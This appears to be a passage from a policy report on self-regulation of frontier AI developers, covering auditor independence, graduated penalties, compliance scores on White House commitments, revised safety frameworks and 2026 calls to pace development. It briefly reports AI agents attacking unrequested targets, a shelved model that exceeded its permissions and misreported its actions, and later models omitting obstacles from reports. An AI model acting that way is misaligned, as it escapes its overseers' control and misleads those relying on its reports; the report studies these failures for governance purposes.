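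The law professor Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* for independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator that the White House controls, because a president could use such a regulator to reward friendly companies or punish critics. But FINRA shows that a private body can answer to a government agency without being part of it. Gadinis' concern is a good reason to give the president little say over individual decisions, but a weaker reason to leave the Authority without any legal support.

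### The position in December 2026

By early December the three companies don't appear to have launched the Authority or announced its rules, members or chief executive. Their schedule extends into early 2027, so they still had time to meet it.

The companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December, and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They will therefore choose auditors before the standards are due, and probably before the Authority can say who is qualified. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reasonably asks who will audit these auditors, though she runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a strict accreditation rule.

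### Who may join and who inspects

Membership should be open to any developer that accepts inspection, including Meta, Cohere and companies outside the United States. This would answer part of Gomez's objection and reduce the competition-law risk. But open membership makes adverse selection more likely, so the Authority should inspect a company before letting it use the Authority's name. A newcomer might spend six months as a candidate, with the same duties as a member but no certificate.

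The three founders shouldn't control the board. Of its eleven seats, they could hold three, smaller developers two, and people independent of the industry six. The founders could then explain what is technically possible but couldn't outvote the independent members.

Companies shouldn't choose their own inspectors either. An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still depend on evaluations done by the companies themselves or by outside evaluators they chose. It proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and handle their funding.

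Good experimental evidence supports separating auditors from the companies they audit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random half of the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), they report that these auditors were far less likely to pass plants that exceeded the pollution limit. The plants assigned these auditors also reduced their pollution.

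Judging whether an AI model would deceive its users is harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, and only a few organisations can do it, so random assignment might leave a company with an auditor who lacks the right skills. The Authority could keep a list of qualified auditors for each kind of test, choose from it without the company's involvement, and have a second team repeat perhaps one test in ten.

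### What the public learns and who pays

INPO keeps its scores within the industry, while FINRA publishes disciplinary records. An AI body could do some of each. It could publish the date of each member's last inspection, the standards checked, whether the member passed and any overdue repairs. At a closed meeting, chief executives could see detailed comparisons of safety controls, but not of what unreleased models can do. Descriptions of unrepaired weaknesses should go only to the people who need them.

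Publishing the results would also let outsiders check the Authority. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a law required factories to report their emissions to a public database, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. For AI, a researcher might use published incidents to check whether companies that passed inspection later had fewer incidents. Companies that monitor their models well may find and report more incidents, so the researcher would need to know how each company looks for them.

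Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need world-class staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. No other source seems likely to provide as much. But a company might threaten to withhold money after a bad report. To reduce this risk, members could pay three years' fees in advance, in proportion to their spending on training models, with no refund if they leave. If the Authority cost $200 million a year and one member did 40% of the members' total spending, that member would owe $240 million at the start. A frontier developer could afford that, but the Authority would depend on its largest member when the three years ended. Capping each company's share, at 25% for example, would reduce this dependence, but the other members would have to pay more.

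### Penalties that increase with the breach

A penalty has to be large enough to deter breaches even though some will go undiscovered. In the earlier example of two companies and a six-week test, a company got 3 if both complied and 5 if it alone broke the rule. The expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery, must therefore be at least 2. If inspectors discover four in five breaches, a penalty of 2.5 is enough, but if they discover only one in four, it has to be 8. Better inspection allows smaller penalties, which members are more likely to accept.

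Deterring breaches could still require very large fines. If releasing a model early were worth $500 million and inspectors discovered half of all breaches, the fine would have to be $1 billion. A voluntary body probably couldn't collect that from a company that would rather leave than pay, so it has to combine moderate fines with other consequences.

The penalties also need to start small. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems successfully for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she found that they typically used graduated penalties, which are light for a first or minor offence and become heavier if the offence is serious or the person repeats it. People sometimes break a rule by mistake, and a severe punishment can turn a cooperative member into an opponent. For an AI developer, the steps might be:

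1. The Authority sends a private notice and gives the company 14 days to correct the problem.
2. If the company misses this deadline, the Authority informs the company's board and the other members' chief executives.
3. After another 30 days, it publishes its finding and keeps part of a deposit that the company paid when it joined.
4. For a serious breach, it suspends the company's certificate and informs the government, insurers and large customers.
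5. If the company still refuses to comply, the Authority expels it and publishes the reasons.

A late incident report would start at the first step, while deliberately hiding an incident or giving inspectors false records should start at the fourth. Reporting a near miss should not itself carry a penalty. An independent panel should hear appeals, since rivals on the board might otherwise use the penalties to slow down a competitor. The panel would also help the body defend its penalties in court. King and Lenox note that competition law often restricts the penalties that members of an industry can impose on each other, and an order to delay a release would be especially risky for the reasons given in the last section.

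Expulsion deters companies only if they value membership. Responsible Care's members could at least fear losing their trade association's services, but an AI developer that lost its certificate might keep all its customers. Insurers could make the certificate more valuable by charging certified companies less, as the nuclear insurer does. Government departments could also limit their purchases of AI services to developers that pass inspection by the Authority or an equivalent body. This restriction, which resembles the purchasing rule for synthetic DNA, would also affect developers outside the Authority. It would work best on companies that want government contracts and have hardly any effect on a foreign developer that gives its models away.

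### What the government does if the body fails

The Authority could fail if a large developer refuses to join, members ignore its decisions, or its inspectors become too friendly with the companies. No penalty inside the Authority would solve the last problem, and King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". Someone outside would have to be able to check the inspectors' work, as the SEC does with FINRA.

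By September, the White House had declined to provide this supervision. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the Accord as a path towards self-regulation but agrees that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. State governments may answer some of them. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes how three states have laid the groundwork for independent auditors to check developers' safety procedures and legal compliance, much as accounting firms check accounts. A state could accept the Authority's inspections as evidence of compliance, and stop accepting them if they proved unreliable.

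A federal law could go further and require each frontier developer either to join an approved body or to accept direct government inspection. Developers would then have a reason to join, and leaving would no longer free them from the rules. The government would approve the body's standards, review its penalties and repeat a sample of its inspections. It should also state in advance when it would withdraw approval, for instance if the body went a year without inspecting a member or concealed a serious breach.

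The companies could make the Authority more credible without waiting for Congress. They could sign contracts that require it to tell the government's testing centre within seven days if a member refuses an inspection, fails to correct a serious problem or resigns during an investigation. INPO had no power to close Peach Bottom, but it could speak to an agency that did. The testing centre can't close an AI company, so reporting to it would be a much weaker threat. Officials would at least know which developer to ask about, and members of Congress would have a specific case to examine.

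## How AI developers' promises have fared under commercial pressure

No industry body yet inspects whether AI developers keep their promises, but researchers have tried to judge this from what the companies publish. By the end of 2024, the largest developers had done much of what they promised the White House in 2023, and they did best where keeping a promise also helped sell their products. OpenAI and Anthropic later rewrote their safety policies to take more account of what rivals do. Both companies released new models in November 2026, after calling for slower AI development in September.

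### Scores on the 2023 White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The scoring had four steps:

1. Split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.
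2. Collect what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports.
3. Have two researchers separately score each company on each indicator. A company got 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator required, and 0 if they didn't.
4. Discuss the disagreements as a team. The two researchers had agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%.

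The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each got 67%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

The differences between promises are more useful to someone drafting a rule than the differences between companies:

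| What the company promised | Companies that showed they had done it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Join a forum that actually shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share safety information with governments | 2 |
| Red-team its models for every listed risk | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
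| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it also does to advertise them. All 16 also got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through their 2024 agreements with the institute. Companies seem to have kept the promise to join a forum much more often than the promise to share non-public information.

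Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) met two of the three indicators. Companies also scored low on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. They scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but companies that made neither got those points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

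### What the scores can't show

A score of 0 may mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise without publishing the evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required public reports. This ambiguity matters most for the security of model weights, because a company has good reasons not to publish details of its defences that could help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company had published evidence on every indicator for weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

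The scoring was also generous because it gave a company credit for a helpful step even if the company also undermined that step. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, well above the average for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. If so, companies with high scores may have acted the same way without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and whether it differs from what they would otherwise have done. A company might exaggerate the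 difference, but it would at least have to describe one.

The White House fixed one flaw in the text early, in September 2023. It replaced the unclear reference to the industry's current frontier, so that the commitments covered any model more powerful than each company's own best.

### The Seoul safety frameworks

The Seoul signatories' safety frameworks were due before the summit in France in February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones (MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai), still hadn't published one by November 2025. The eight companies broke a promise that required little of them and was one of the easiest in the field to check, and they faced no obvious penalty.

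In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawing on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. The scores were low. In earlier SaferAI ratings, which Time reported in July 2025, Anthropic had the top score, 35%.

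Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural for a young industry, since airlines and nuclear operators have had decades to learn. Their more serious criticism is that the commitments are too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do in a given situation, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

A well-written framework also isn't evidence that a company follows it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that it often remained unclear whether companies followed their frameworks, and argued for outside reviews. At the time, only Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 stood out for promising to commission them.

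OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a developer has kept its promises. Under its framework, OpenAI has promised to stop developing any model that reaches a "critical" level of risk until its safeguards are good enough. In the 2025 version, a model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the breach may have crossed this threshold. OpenAI hadn't confirmed whether it did.

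OpenAI nevertheless did some of what the pledge would have required. It deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model and restricted access to it. According to Axios, Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training. These steps showed real restraint, but OpenAI decided on them case by case. A company that pauses this way, without saying that it has reached a threshold, can resume without having to show that it has met the conditions for resuming.

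### Matching clauses and rewritten thresholds

A matching clause in a company's safety policy lets the company relax a safeguard if a rival goes ahead without one. In April 2025, OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework, the policy for models that could cause severe harm. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

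The clause requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reasoning is that once a dangerous capability is freely available elsewhere, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm but still drive customers away.

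This reasoning is sound for a single model, since refusing to help a criminal may achieve little if a rival's model gives the same help. But the last condition still allows a large reduction in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 60%. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 65% and still be more protective than the rival. If every careful company has such a clause, the least careful developer of a comparable model largely determines how far the others may weaken their safeguards.

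A matching clause can still be useful in a rule of conduct. In the repeated game between two developers, each complies because it expects the other to respond to a breach, and a matching clause lets them state that response in advance. It also makes joining less risky, because a member won't have to restrain itself indefinitely while its rivals don't. However, the clause deters only a rival that has something to lose, and a developer that never accepted the rule may not care. A drafter could limit the damage by letting an outside body decide whether a rival has released a comparable model, and by making any relaxation expire after, say, 90 days.

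Companies have also moved the thresholds themselves. The comparison below paraphrases the main changes:

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 and 2025 | Release a model only if the risk that remains after safeguards is medium or lower | Release a model with high-risk capabilities if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |
| Anthropic, 2023 and 2026 | Pause training of more dangerous models if the safeguards for them aren't ready | Delay development if Anthropic leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |

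OpenAI's change is partly a matter of wording, since both versions let the company release a dangerous model once it has made the model safe enough. But the new version removed persuasion from the tracked dangers, leaving it to usage policies and other rules. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that OpenAI had also stopped requiring tests of fine-tuned models, which have extra training for a particular purpose, and had left this out of its list of changes.

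### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's change was larger. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required the safeguards for each level of capability to be ready before the company went further. It was the best-known example of a developer promising to stop on its own. Anthropic later added a matching clause, and in May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

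In February 2026, a new version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's promise to stop even if its competitors didn't, and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models while its competitors carried on. Anthropic also argued that the science of testing hadn't produced the clear thresholds it had hoped for in 2023. It replaced the promise with regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

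Chris Painter of METR, the AI evaluation organisation, had seen an early draft. He liked the public reports and goals but worried that if there were no fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm. His concern seems right, because a company that weighs everything together can always find a reason to continue for another month. A fixed threshold would force it to make a decision, even if the threshold were slightly misplaced.

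The new condition could also mean that neither company in a close race has to delay, because each may believe that the other is level or ahead. OpenAI's 2018 charter has the opposite gap, since it requires nothing of a company that believes it is ahead. Both promises depend on a company's opinion of its own position, which commercial pressure can easily influence.

Anthropic (2026) lists three further versions of the policy that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Each comes with a marked-up copy, which is good practice because critics can see exactly what the company changed. But if a promise changes every five or six weeks, rivals can't rely on it when they decide what to do themselves.

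The roadmap has produced at least one clear result. In February Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method that could find ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic met the goal on 6 October, after comparing the method with bounties that ran from April to September. The goal was better than most promises in the field because it had a deadline and a measurable target. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, and the goal did not require it to hold back a model if it missed the target.

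### From a staff statement to a call for pacing

By June 2026 the leading developers were openly discussing a slowdown, but only one that others joined. Anthropic supported a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had said a day earlier that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI innovation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

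The staff statement *Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July. Company leaders signed it too, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language. The statement did not call for any company to slow down at that point, so a company could support it without changing its plans. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted only the ability to pause later.

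On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* went further, giving two reasons why he had changed his mind about speed. First, AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, and progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer. Second, in the Hugging Face breach, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

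He also answered an old objection to slowing down, that nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He thinks this was a good objection in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. By 2026 researchers could study these problems in real systems, so an extra year or two might be very valuable. If he is right, people should judge a slowdown partly by what a company does with the time.

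The essay set out three steps, and only the first bound Anthropic immediately. The company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, with office space, badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. The second step was coordination between companies in democratic countries, and the third was an attempt at agreements with authoritarian governments.

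Altman endorsed the call the same day and matched the promise on evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports no specific promise from him. Berkowitz also notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, so Musk was not responding purely as a rival.

The companies therefore committed to inspection, but not to a slower pace. The biologists of 1974 had at least listed the experiments they would postpone, whereas no developer said in September which model it would delay, by how long, or what rate of progress would be too fast. The White House Accord later that month didn't specify these either. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

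### What the companies did next

| Date in 2026 | Event | How it fits the call for pacing |
|---|---|---|
| September | OpenAI puts off its stock market listing | Fits restraint and ordinary business caution |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it won't release GPT-6.1 Astra | Restraint |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Points the other way |
| November | Anthropic introduces Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | Points the other way |
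| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading | Fits both |
| 30 November | Anthropic reveals a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | Restraint, though outsiders can't check the original schedule |

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving something up for safety. It had planned to launch the model in October but said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its permissions, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Both weaknesses would be worrying after the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches.

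The cost to OpenAI is harder to estimate. An agent that exceeds its permissions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and another public breach could have been very expensive. OpenAI also had a replacement within about two months. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reported that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and did about as well on most other alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. OpenAI said extra instructions in its coding agent substantially reduced these omissions.

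The comparison suggests that OpenAI's internal standard is real, because one model failed it, but that a model can pass while getting worse at some kinds of honest reporting. An outsider would need to know the pass mark for each test to tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem or accepted it. OpenAI could publish these marks before it tests the next model.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month as its statements about the pause, so it can't have stopped releasing models altogether. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes pausing launches as one of several voluntary practices. The delay with a stated length is to the next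 model's pretraining, which is the first and longest stage of training.

Amodei said the company delayed mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair, since a six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. The delay is also a sign of how slowly the earlier promises had worked, because protecting weights was the 2023 commitment on which companies had shown the least progress.

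Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. If the company trained such a model every three months, the wait would cover about 15% of the time between models, and staff could presumably continue the research with the previous model, so the effect on speed would be small. The main benefit may be having a rule that an evaluator inside the company can check and that Anthropic or a government could later extend to a longer wait.

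Some delays weren't the companies' choice, so a late model isn't always evidence of restraint. Nolan reports that US government restrictions led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer, and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

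The November releases didn't break the September promises, because neither company had promised to release fewer models. Amodei had written that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. But if a company can call for slower progress in September and release a stronger model in November without contradicting itself, rivals can learn very little from the call about what the company will do next. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a policy on the speed of development, separate from its safeguards for individual models. To be useful, the policy would have to include a rate or a date that the company could miss.

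### Investors and stock market listings

Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. A 1% fall in the share price from that level would cost shareholders $17.5 billion, so a delay that disappoints investors can be expensive even if the company loses no customers.

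The structure in Anthropic's October filing prevents shareholders from simply voting for a faster schedule. A trust whose trustees may not directly hold company stock elects a majority of the board, and the seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. This is considerably more protection than most listed companies have. But the share price still puts pressure on the company, because it affects how cheaply the company can raise money and how well it can pay staff. The founders may also want growth for their own reasons.

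Anthropic announced the training delay 11 days after its shares began trading. A cynic could say that it waited until it had investors' money, while a more sympathetic observer could say that it volunteered bad news when its share price had become public and volatile. By 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price. Many things move a share price in two weeks, but investors evidently didn't treat a six-week delay as a disaster. This is some evidence against other developers' claim that investors are a reason not to wait.

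OpenAI, by contrast, said it would hold off on going public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, according to Huamani and Chan. This probably reduced the short-term pressure to show rapid growth. But OpenAI had also just suffered an embarrassing breach, which gave it ordinary commercial reasons to postpone selling shares. Private companies also face pressure from investors, who have already paid for computing power and expect a return.

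The companies' policies are the strongest sign that commercial pressure limits restraint, because in them the companies gave competition as their reason. OpenAI's matching clause and Anthropic's 2026 revision both rest on the argument that stopping alone achieves little. Neither company was listed on a stock market when it adopted that argument.

### Whether a slowdown suits the leaders

Critics quickly suggested that the companies were calling for a slowdown because they would profit from it. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation carried by EconoTimes, lists several ways the leading companies could benefit. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching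 up. A voluntary slowdown might put off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on artificial superintelligence. It would also give the companies time to earn back what they had spent, and a respectable explanation if their models stopped improving for technical reasons.

Dave Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made his proposal. The company was preparing to list its shares, had made a profit in two consecutive quarters and was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf thinks the industry shouldn't police itself even if Amodei is sincere. This is a stronger argument than the accusation of a plot, since a sincere person can still prefer safety rules that suit their company.

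More than a thousand people at rival companies signed the July statement, so they are unlikely to have done so as part of a shared commercial strategy. Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer who signed it, says in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026) that every signatory he knows is sincere. He suspects that people look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signatories meant what they said. He can speak only for the people he knows, however, and employees who own shares also have financial interests.

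The leaked bill that Anthropic circulated in October also fits poorly with the charge that the company wants to bury its competitors in regulation, though it doesn't reflect well on the company either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. A company trying to burden its competitors would have asked for strict licensing, while one trying to avoid regulation might have written something more like this draft. Critics need to say which of these motives they are alleging, because the two lead to opposite policies.

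Whether a slowdown favours the leader depends on how the rule works. Suppose the leader is three months ahead, and a rule makes every company develop AI at half its previous speed. The second company now needs six months to reach the leader's present level, so the rule has doubled the leader's head start. A rule that stops everyone at a fixed level of capability shrinks the head start, because the leader reaches the limit first and has to wait while the others catch up. Fixed testing costs favour larger companies, as they do in any mandatory scheme.

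Anthropic's steps do it little good commercially. Its training delay applies only to Anthropic and gives its rivals an extra six weeks. The 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a company that is behind would not have to observe it. But the limits Anthropic supports on chip sales to other countries clearly help American developers, whatever their effect on safety.

Amodei argues that a leader can instead use its position to start a "Race to the Top". The company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and others copy it to attract staff and customers. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. OpenAI's promise to copy the embedded evaluators within hours is a good example of this influence. But Amodei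 admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running both races and encouraging others to do the same, while the standard at the "top" is still far too low. The compliance record gives him some support. The companies with the best scores in 2025 were the ones whose models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. Those companies may have been more open about such failures than others, and their models were more capable of causing them. But a rule that rewards a company for being better than its rivals can't ensure that it is careful enough. The leading companies also have the most to lose from a rule that sets an absolute limit, so their willingness to accept one would be better evidence of their motives than anything they have written.
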